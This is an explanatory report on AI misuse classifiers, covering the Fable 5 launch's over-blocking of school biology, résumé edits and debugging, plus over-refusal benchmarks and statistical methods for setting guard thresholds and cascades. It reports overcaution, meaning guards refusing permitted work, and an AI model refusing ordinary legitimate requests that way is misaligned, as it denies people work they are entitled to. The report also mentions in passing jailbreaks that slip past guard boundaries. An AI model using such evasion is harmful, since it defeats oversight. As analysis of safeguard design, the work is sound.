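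The average block rate was a poor guide for people who asked about biology. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the types of cancer are, and Claude switched to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, gave the model 120 exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 11 in virology, and 17 of the 30 in college chemistry and medicine. It blocked none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

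With 15 questions per subject, these rates are rough. The true block rate for this kind of school biology question was probably above 80%, but the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but the true rate there could still have been as high as 7%. Even so, the clustering by subject is far too strong to be due to chance.

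Exam questions about computer security passed, but users complained about blocks on practical security work and even on work that merely mentioned security. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists users' bug reports, including one about a refusal to edit an application security architect's résumé. Another user asked Anthropic to allow non-research work on lab-management software.

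After Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June and Anthropic suspended the model. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the new classifier also flagged more benign requests than before during routine coding and debugging.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish.

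| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
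| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

A penetration tester does legitimate work by attacking a company's systems at the company's request. But this policy forbids the tester's request, so the classifier is correct to block it under the policy. A measured false-positive rate would not include that block, and a better classifier trained on the same policy would block the request more reliably. Any estimate of what is lost when requests are blocked therefore has to count legitimate work that the policy forbids separately from over-refusal, which is the blocking of work that the policy allows.

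### What changed from August to November

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Blocked biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5, which reduced the harm from each block.

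Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier rather than only changing the threshold. The new rules describe benign uses in detail, and Anthropic asked internal and outside experts to comment on them before producing new training data. Raising the old threshold would probably have worked badly, because in the June test the guard blocked school biology at least as often as virology. A threshold high enough to allow the giraffe question might well have allowed much of the virology too.

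The 85% figure measures the reduction in fallbacks, not the new classifier's false-positive rate or recall. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, so recall may have fallen somewhat. The size of any loss would help show how much safety the original classifier's breadth had provided.

Anthropic did not loosen its cybersecurity safeguards in the same way. It chose a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic reports that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Improving on the launch version was easy because its safeguards were so broad in June.

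Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and kept strong safeguards in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through the company's recently expanded verification programmes. Verification helps where no threshold can, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. However, it replaces part of the burden of blocked requests with paperwork, and it may be of little use to a student or freelancer without an organisation to apply through.

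By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which is why it charges for those blocks. It still advised professional biologists not to use Fable for research. The two statements are consistent because the policy requires blocking dual-use research.

### The dispute over broad blocking

Anthropic's case starts from the size of the possible harm. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. Users developing such weapons know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and some ordinary research looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen. A classifier that allowed every request with a plausible explanation would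 therefore allow requests from weapons developers too.

A wide margin also makes the classifier harder to defeat. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past its boundary. If that boundary is far from the harmful requests, these jailbreaks expose content that is very unlikely to do harm.

Anthropic also compares the launch with the alternative of holding Fable 5 back for weeks or months while improving the classifiers. Biologists would have been using an older model during the delay anyway. Under broad blocking, they still got Opus 4.8 for biology, and everyone else got Fable 5.

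The people most likely to trigger broad safety classifiers include those who treat disease and secure software, so blocking them harms safety as well as convenience. Anthropic endorses the security community's view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose vulnerabilities.

Blocking also protects nobody if the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic investigated the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It still deployed a classifier that interrupts ordinary debugging more often. Blocking giraffe questions is even harder to defend, since the answers are in textbooks.

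Critics can also argue that Anthropic had options besides broad blocking and delay. It could have written detailed exceptions for benign biology before the launch, or given many more researchers verified access on the first day. The August update took Anthropic only several weeks.

Critics also object to the concentration of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote on X that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity", as Goldman reported. He and the other critics in the article were reacting mainly to the hidden limits on AI research, but the objection also applies to biology if one company decides which laboratories may use the best model. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

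Anthropic's comparison with delay is convincing for June, because a better classifier did not yet exist and biologists were no worse off than if the company had waited. It is a weaker defence of the blocks that remained in November, because by then the company had had five months to build verified access. The argument about the margin is hard to settle from outside the company, because it depends on how many harmful requests a narrower margin would have let through and how much the answers would have added to what weaker models already provide.

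On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The classifiers' shortcomings now affect everyone waiting for those models, whereas in June they mostly affected biologists and security workers.

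### Over-refusal benchmarks

Developers measure over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but are not. Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 safe prompts in XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about historical events. They added 200 contrasting unsafe prompts so a system can't get a perfect result by answering everything.

Cui and colleagues used language models to build the larger OR-Bench in 2024. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. The benchmark has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

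Tests built from tricky benign prompts overstate a guard's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. OR-Bench's hard subset even consists of prompts chosen because models had refused them. Suppose 1% of a product's benign requests are as tricky as XSTest's safe prompts, of which Jev flagged 9.6%, and Jev flags 0.05% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.15%, and two thirds of its false positives would come from the tricky 1%.

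The Fable 5 launch shows how much a single guard's rate can vary with the choice of prompts. The figures come from the independent exam-question test and the outside evaluations collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Requests sent to Fable 5 in June 2026 | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
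| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| All 120 exam questions | 36% |
| High-school biology questions | 100% |

The 36% depends on the choice to draw half the questions from biology, chemistry and medicine, where the guard blocked 43 of 60. If those subjects made up 5% of a product's questions and the guard blocked nothing else, the overall rate would be 3.6%. Over-refusal benchmarks are useful for comparing two guards, or two versions of one guard, on the same difficult prompts. To get a deployment rate, an operator has to weight the results by the deployment's mix of requests or count flags on live traffic.

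### What blocked users do next

The harm from a false block also depends on what the user does afterwards, and there is little systematic evidence about that. The evidence from the Fable 5 case is mainly anecdotal. Some users filed bug reports, others posted examples online, and the evaluators either accepted answers from Opus 4.8 or recorded failures. People who gave up or moved to a competitor without complaining left no public record, so complaints are a poor measure of the total harm.

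On its help page, Anthropic suggests editing a blocked message and trying again. An attacker testing a guard does the same, so the operator can't tell from a retry whether the original block was wrong. Reviewers would first have to label a sample of blocked requests and then look at what the legitimate users did next.

An operator can also estimate the effect of a block by comparing users whose benign requests scored just above the threshold with users whose benign requests scored just below it. The two groups should be similar except that the classifier blocked one group's requests. If 70% of the blocked group and 75% of the other group return within a week, the block probably kept about 5 in every 100 blocked users from returning that week. The estimate applies only to requests near the threshold, but those are the ones a small change in the threshold would affect.

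## Choosing the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. Some operators assign rough weights to both kinds. Others limit one kind of error, or the number of flags, and accept the error rates that result.

| Rule | What the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
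| Minimise expected cost | The base rate and the relative cost of the two errors | Costs are hard to price |
| Cap the false-positive rate | Scores of benign requests from the deployment | Ignores how much harm the guard catches |
| Cap the flag rate | Scores of unlabelled traffic | Works badly during attacks |
| Require a minimum recall | Scores of harmful requests | Ignores how many benign requests the guard blocks |

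### Minimising expected cost

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. The expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) × the cost of a false block, and the expected cost of allowing it is p × the cost of a miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

p / (1 − p) ≥ cost of a false block / cost of a miss

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the operator should block every request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and points out that refusing a large credit card transaction can be rational even when the transaction is most likely legitimate. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 follows the same logic.

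The rule needs the probability of harm in live traffic. Adding the log-odds correction for a new base rate turns it into a rule for calibrated scores. The operator should flag a request when

logit(score) ≥ log(cost of a false block / cost of a miss) + logit(π₀) − logit(π)

where π₀ is the base rate of the calibration set and π is the base rate of the deployment. For scores calibrated on a balanced set, logit(π₀) is 0, and the thresholds are:

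| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Threshold at a 1% base rate | Threshold at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.091 |

On a balanced benchmark, a threshold of 0.5 is right for a 0.1% base rate only if a miss is as bad as 999 false blocks. The same is true of the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this index on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items to set what it calls the optimal threshold for guards. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false-positive rate. In a million requests at a 0.1% base rate, a point of recall is 10 harmful requests, while a point of false-positive rate is 9,990 harmless ones.

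A threshold of 0.5 isn't reliable on benchmarks either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 peaked at around 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. That result depends on those guards' scores and the benchmark's mix of prompts, so it doesn't justify using 0.1 where harmful requests are rare.

An operator without calibrated scores can still minimise cost by measuring recall and the false-positive rate at each candidate threshold and picking the one with the lowest value of

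cost per request = cost of a miss × π × (1 − recall) + cost of a false block × (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically for classifiers that rank items well but give probabilities that are too extreme, as many guards do.

So far, correct decisions cost nothing. If staff review every flag, a correct flag has a cost too, and the threshold for the probability of harm becomes

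(cost of a false block + cost of a review) / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

With a loss of 1 for each false block, 1 for each review and 100 for each miss, the threshold is about 2%, twice what it would be without reviews.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, to reflect the lost profit, and 0 for refusing a bad one. But the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal, and the profit should be counted under approved loans. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting a user's subscription as a loss when the guard wrongly blocks them and also as a gain when it doesn't.

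### Comparing two settings

The choice is often between a few settings with known error rates. Here are the results for a million requests at a 0.1% base rate.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90% | 4% | 100 | 39,960 |
| High threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 |
| No guard | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |

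The low threshold stops 200 more harmful requests than the high one and blocks 38,961 more benign ones. It is better than the high threshold only if missing one harmful request is worse than blocking about 195 benign ones. The high threshold is better than no guard if missing one harmful request is worse than blocking about 1.4 benign ones.

The break-even cost for any two settings is

(difference in false-positive rate × (1 − π)) / (difference in recall × π)

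At a base rate of 1%, the low threshold is better if a miss is more than about 19 times as bad as a false block. A tenfold error in estimating the base rate therefore matters about as much as a tenfold error in estimating how bad a miss is relative to a false block.

### Costs that are hard to price

Most harmful requests that get past a guard probably cause no harm, since the model may refuse anyway or the user may never act on the answer, but a few could contribute to a disaster. If a false block costs $0.50, the low threshold is better when the average miss costs more than about $97. If one miss in a million leads to $10 million of damage, the average miss costs $10, and the high threshold is better. If one in 10,000 does, the average miss costs $1,000, and the low threshold is much better. Few operators could tell which of these rates is closer to the truth.

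But an operator only needs to judge whether a miss is worse than the break-even number of false blocks. Drummond and Holte (2005) discuss judging classifiers by their expected cost over a range of possible error costs. In the example, the high threshold is best if one miss is as bad as 1.4 to 195 false blocks, and the low threshold is best between 195 and about 9,600. Above that, blocking every request would be best. If nearly all plausible values fall in one range, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision.

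The consequences of allowing or refusing also differ between requests. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a transaction gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is at least 15%, but a $10,000 transaction if the chance is at least 2%. Likewise, a guard that gives separate scores for spam and for biological weapons should have a separate threshold for each. The weapons threshold should be lower because the harm is greater, but if those requests are also much rarer, their lower base rate pushes the threshold back up.

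Each false block probably does more harm when the blocks fall on the same few users, because those users may have to give up the tool.

### Capping the false-positive rate

Instead of weighting the two types of error directly, the operator can cap the rate of one and then minimise the other. For example, the operator might let the guard block at most 1 in 1,000 benign requests, and use the lowest threshold that meets this limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

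The simplest way to set the threshold is from the highest benign scores:

1. Collect benign requests from the deployment that the guard's developers did not train it on.
2. Score them and sort the scores.
3. Set the threshold just above the highest score that would break the cap. For a cap of 0.1% and 10,000 requests, that is the 11th highest score, so the guard flags 10 of them.

A threshold chosen to fix the false-positive rate does not depend on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for one class and on 2 for the other. If the second class is the harmful one, a threshold of 1.65 keeps the false-positive rate at 5% at any base rate. The threshold that minimises total errors is 1.0 when the classes are equally common. When harmful items become twice as common as benign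 ones, it falls to 0.65, which raises the false-positive rate from 16% to 26%.

This stability is useful when the base rate is uncertain, but it can also make a badly chosen cap harder to notice. If only 0.1% of items in the same example are harmful, a threshold of 1.65 catches 64% of them, but only about 1.3% of its flags are correct. Minimising total errors would set the threshold too high, at 4.45, which catches only 0.7% of harmful items. An operator should therefore check the precision a cap gives at the expected base rate before adopting it.

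### How many benign prompts a cap needs

If a guard flags none of 3,000 benign prompts, its false-positive rate could still be about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes many more prompts. The number of false positives in a sample typically varies by about its square root, so a standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 false positives. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about 100,000 benign prompts, which gives a 95% margin of about 20% of the rate either way.

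A threshold's true false-positive rate can exceed the rate measured on the prompts used to choose it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured false-positive rate within 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% for about half the datasets, because this method leaves no margin for sampling error. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

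Their solution is to allow fewer flags. Suppose the cap is α and the operator accepts a probability δ of exceeding it. If the true false-positive rate were exactly α, the number of flags among n benign prompts would follow a binomial distribution. The method finds the largest number m for which the chance of m or fewer flags is at most δ, and sets the threshold so that the guard flags m of the prompts. For a cap of 0.1% and a δ of 5%:

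| Benign prompts | Flags under the simple method | Flags under the stricter method | Share flagged under the stricter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | No threshold qualifies | – |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.067% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.083% |

With 10,000 prompts, the simple method has about a 58% chance of exceeding the cap. The stricter method reduces this chance to at most 5%, but its threshold is higher and its recall lower. Both differences shrink as the number of prompts grows.

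The smallest sample that works is the one for which (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 prompts for a 5% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction also turns benign scores into a guarantee. For each new request, it computes

p-value = (1 + number of benign calibration requests that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and flags the request if the p-value is at most α. The p-value is not the probability that the request is benign. It shows how unusual the score would be for a benign request.

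With 10,000 calibration requests and a cap of 0.1%, this rule flags a request if at most 9 calibration requests score at least as high. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With any one sample, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 0.1% can still be about 46%. An operator who sets a threshold once and keeps it for months would therefore do better with Tong and colleagues' method.

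*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal thresholds for detecting phishing and spam in public email collections. It compared a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, with two general-purpose models prompted for a probability. The target false-positive rate was 1%.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
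|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal method met the target for all three, but its advantage probably came more from tied scores than from the conformal guarantee. The ordinary thresholds came from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. If a threshold had flagged only 1% of those, a rate of 4% on similar emails would be almost impossible by chance. More likely, the threshold fell on a score that many legitimate emails shared, and the rule flagged all of them. An operator can avoid this by counting how many benign items the guard flags at each possible threshold, including those tied at the threshold. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that conformal calibration doesn't separate the classes any better and that an ordinary threshold could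 give identical decisions.

When a classifier produces few distinct scores, an operator may have no good threshold to choose from. GPT-4o's false-positive rate jumped from 0.1% at one threshold to 1.5% at the next. When Bista and colleagues ran it with some randomness and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 for a single run to 105. Recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

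### When the sample doesn't match the traffic

These guarantees hold only if the calibration requests resemble future benign requests. Tong and colleagues assume that all of these requests are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and future requests is equally likely. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists situations that break this condition, including hand-picked benchmarks, updates to the system, and people who choose their inputs after seeing the calibration data. A guarantee based on 100,000 OR-Bench prompts therefore applies only to requests like those in OR-Bench.

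The false-positive rate can exceed the cap even when the new data is fairly similar to the calibration data. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT for a 1% rate on legitimate emails from Enron, but the rate was 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, thresholds set for a 5% rate on training data gave about 6% on test data.

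A new kind of benign request can push the false-positive rate proportionally further above a strict cap than a loose one. If the guard always flags a new kind of request that makes up 1% of benign traffic, a 5% false-positive rate rises to about 6%, but a 0.1% rate rises to about 1.1%, which is 11 times the cap. Collecting more of the old kind of request doesn't reduce this error. Requests from the same account also tend to be alike, so 100,000 requests from 500 users give a less precise estimate of the false-positive rate than 100,000 requests from 50,000 users.

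Harmful requests in the supposedly benign sample cause the opposite problem. Suppose an operator treats 100,000 live requests as benign, although 100 of them are harmful, and sets the threshold to flag the 100 highest-scoring ones. If 70 of those are harmful, the guard flags only 30 benign requests, so the threshold is higher than the cap requires. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adapts the method of Tong and colleagues to mislabelled data, and its threshold is never higher than the original one. For a guard, having people check the few hundred highest-scoring requests and remove the harmful ones from the sample may be simpler.

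### Capping the flag rate

An operator can cap the flag rate without labeled data by setting the threshold from the scores of all traffic. This suits systems in which people check every flag. If reviewers can handle 800 flags a day and the product gets a million requests a day, the flag rate can be at most 0.08%.

A tight cap on flags limits recall, however good the classifier is. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, so with a cap of 800 flags, recall can't exceed 80%. If that is too low, the operator needs more reviewers or a system that handles some flags automatically.

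The cap also shouldn't move the threshold from hour to hour. Suppose an attacker's script adds 20,000 harmful requests in one day, bringing the total to 21,000. If the system raises its threshold to stay within 800 flags, at least 20,200 of them get through. If the threshold were fixed in advance from ordinary traffic, the number of flags would jump, which would also alert the operator to the attack. The system could keep blocking flagged requests automatically and send only a sample to reviewers.

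### Requiring a minimum recall

If a single miss could be catastrophic, an operator may start by choosing the recall they need. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes the strictest version, a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the guard misses nothing in the test set. But with 100 harmful examples, true recall could still be as low as 97%, and one harmless example mislabelled as harmful could lower the threshold a lot.

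Recall also depends heavily on which harmful prompts are in the test set. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that Jev gave AdvBench prompts very high scores, so the share answered stayed near zero over a wide range of thresholds. The unsafe prompts in XSTest had lower scores and were much more sensitive to the threshold. A threshold that meets a recall requirement on AdvBench could therefore miss many subtler requests. Attackers also change their prompts in response to the guard, whereas most benign users don't, so measured recall is usually less dependable than the measured false-positive rate.

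A recall requirement does not limit the number of wrongly blocked requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers put robustness first when designing it and setting its thresholds, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

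Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False positives on ordinary benign traffic | 50 |
| Missed attacks | 5 |
| False positives on hard negatives (benign requests that resemble attacks) | 2 |

They explain that attacks are very rare and that they can accept occasional false positives on hard negatives. Their weights count one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic as much as ten points of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and not to counts, the number of false blocks equivalent to one miss depends on the base rate. In a million requests at a 0.1% base rate, one point of false positives is 9,990 false blocks and ten points of missed attacks is 100 misses, so a miss counts as much as about 100 false blocks.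 At a base rate of 0.01%, a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false blocks.

The weights were originally 50, 1 and 2, but Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For one probe, false positives on ordinary traffic then rose from 0.11% to 0.5%, and missed attacks among short prompts fell from 17.6% to 11.4%. At a 0.1% base rate, that change is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 62 false blocks. They also tried a metric with hard limits on false-positive rates but found its sudden jumps confusing.

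The validation data contained only short prompts and no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected how the study ranked its probes but not the thresholds. Some of the thresholds failed badly when Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
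|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax (20 heads) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 87.88% |
| Rolling-means attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The MultiMax probe has several parts, called heads, and adds up the highest value that each head gives to any token. A longer prompt has more tokens that could produce a high value by chance, which probably explains the false positives. The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, so the harmless tokens in a long prompt can outweigh a short attack. A separate threshold for long prompts might help both probes, but the operator would need benign and harmful long prompts to set it. The rolling-means probe, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, did much better with the threshold from short prompts.

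Even the short-prompt validation set was small for measuring such low rates. It had 8,283 benign prompts, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean only about eight false positives.

### How Anthropic set its thresholds

After the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, Sharma and colleagues built a second guard, for chemical weapons, with one classifier for requests and another for responses. They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits:

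- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations than without the guard
- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat requests
- at most 5 points more false positives on OR-Bench

This is the Neyman–Pearson approach with several caps, including a looser one for deliberately tricky prompts. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It stopped over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone.

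Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a simpler rule for several later systems, setting thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. They then measured flag rates on Anthropic's own traffic. For the final system, they used a shadow deployment, running the guard on live traffic for a month without blocking anything. They also paid people to try to break each system and counted the serious vulnerabilities found.

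| System | Flag rate on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but much of that drop may come from differences in measurement. The 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of queries flagged, and the guards followed different policies and protected different models. In the like-for-like table, the flag rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems flagged even less. The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The final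 system's lower vulnerability rate is also encouraging, but it is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, too few to rule out chance.

WildChat was a reasonable stand-in for production traffic in this case. Systems with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic. Because the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, the final system would have blocked at most about 1 in 2,000 benign queries. The flag rate doesn't show what share of harmful queries the system caught.

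### Two-stage cascades

A guard can have a much lower threshold if a flag leads to a second check instead of a block. In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores all traffic and passes suspicious requests to a more accurate one. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, then

overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on escalated requests
overall false-positive rate = first-stage rate × second-stage rate on escalated requests

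Suppose the first stage of a two-stage classifier has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which is too high for it to block requests on its own. The second stage catches 92% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1% of the benign ones. Together they have a recall of about 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 47% of the blocked requests are harmful, compared with 2.2% for a single classifier with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate.

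The first stage also raises the base rate for the second. Out of a million requests, it escalates 980 harmful and 99,900 benign ones, so nearly 1% of the requests that reach the second stage are harmful. The operator should use this higher base rate when setting the second threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues used a minimum-recall rule for the first stage of their two-stage system, setting its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, so the cascade used about 43% as much as running the second on everything. In the final system, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so it cleared more than 99% of the escalated queries.

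In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe can also block a request on its own, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the requests that score between the probe's lower and upper thresholds. To choose the thresholds, one can start by sending every request to Flash, then gradually let the probe classify the lowest-scoring requests as benign and the highest-scoring ones as harmful. Each step moves whichever threshold adds less weighted error per call to Flash saved. The combination with the lowest error sent about 8% of requests to Flash and outperformed either model alone. A cheaper combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

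A theoretical result supports checking the middle of the range. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that wants to test as few patients as possible while keeping its overall rate of wrong diagnoses below a limit. If the hospital knows each patient's risk and the limit applies only on average, the best policy is to test the patients whose risk is closest to 50%. For a guard, a limit on overall errors is almost meaningless when harm is rare, so the band it checks should surround the probability of harm at which blocking and allowing are equally bad in expectation. That probability is about 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block.

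In a cascade, the second stage can't catch a harmful request that the first stage lets through, so an operator should test the first stage's recall, which is a ceiling for the whole system. The two stages may also make the same mistakes. If the first classifier wrongly flags a benign question about explosives, the second is more likely to flag it than an average benign request. The second stage's false-positive rate is therefore probably higher on escalated requests than on all traffic, and multiplying the two stages' rates from separate benchmarks would understate the cascade's false-positive rate. The operator has to measure the second stage on requests that the first stage escalated.

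## Checking error rates in each subject domain

Correcting for a new base rate assumes that benign requests in the deployment get the same scores as benign requests in the calibration set. But a chemist's ordinary questions mention toxic substances and reactions, so they tend to score higher than a general user's, and the same threshold flags more of them. The false-positive rate therefore depends on who uses the product, even if the share of harmful requests stays the same.

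### How the mix of subjects changes the rate

The overall false-positive rate is a weighted average:

overall false-positive rate = sum over domains of (domain's share of benign requests × domain's false-positive rate)

Suppose a guard flags 0.05% of benign general requests and 5% of benign specialist ones. Its recall is 70%, and the base rate is 0.1%.

| Specialists' share of benign requests | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Precision |
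|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 41% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

In the first product, specialists send only 1% of the benign requests, but half of the wrongly blocked ones are theirs.

A base-rate correction can make this problem worse. If the operator moves the guard from the first product to the second and assumes label shift, the flag-rate formula gives a base rate of 3.6%, although the true rate is still 0.1%. The correction then raises the estimated probability of harm for every request. A rule that weighs missed harmful requests against wrongly blocked ones would therefore lower the threshold, blocking even more specialists.

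Recall is also a weighted average, with each domain weighted by its share of harmful requests. Domains can be defined by prompt length as well as subject, because length matters in the same way. Some Gemini probes, for example, failed on long prompts.

### Chemistry questions and a chemical-weapons guard

Sharma and colleagues used WildChat and OR-Bench, neither of which is mainly about chemistry, to set the thresholds of Anthropic's chemical-weapons guard. They then measured how often the guard blocked chemistry questions.

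| Test | Blocked by the guard |
|---|---|
| General Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (added refusals) |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (added refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions | 1.50% |
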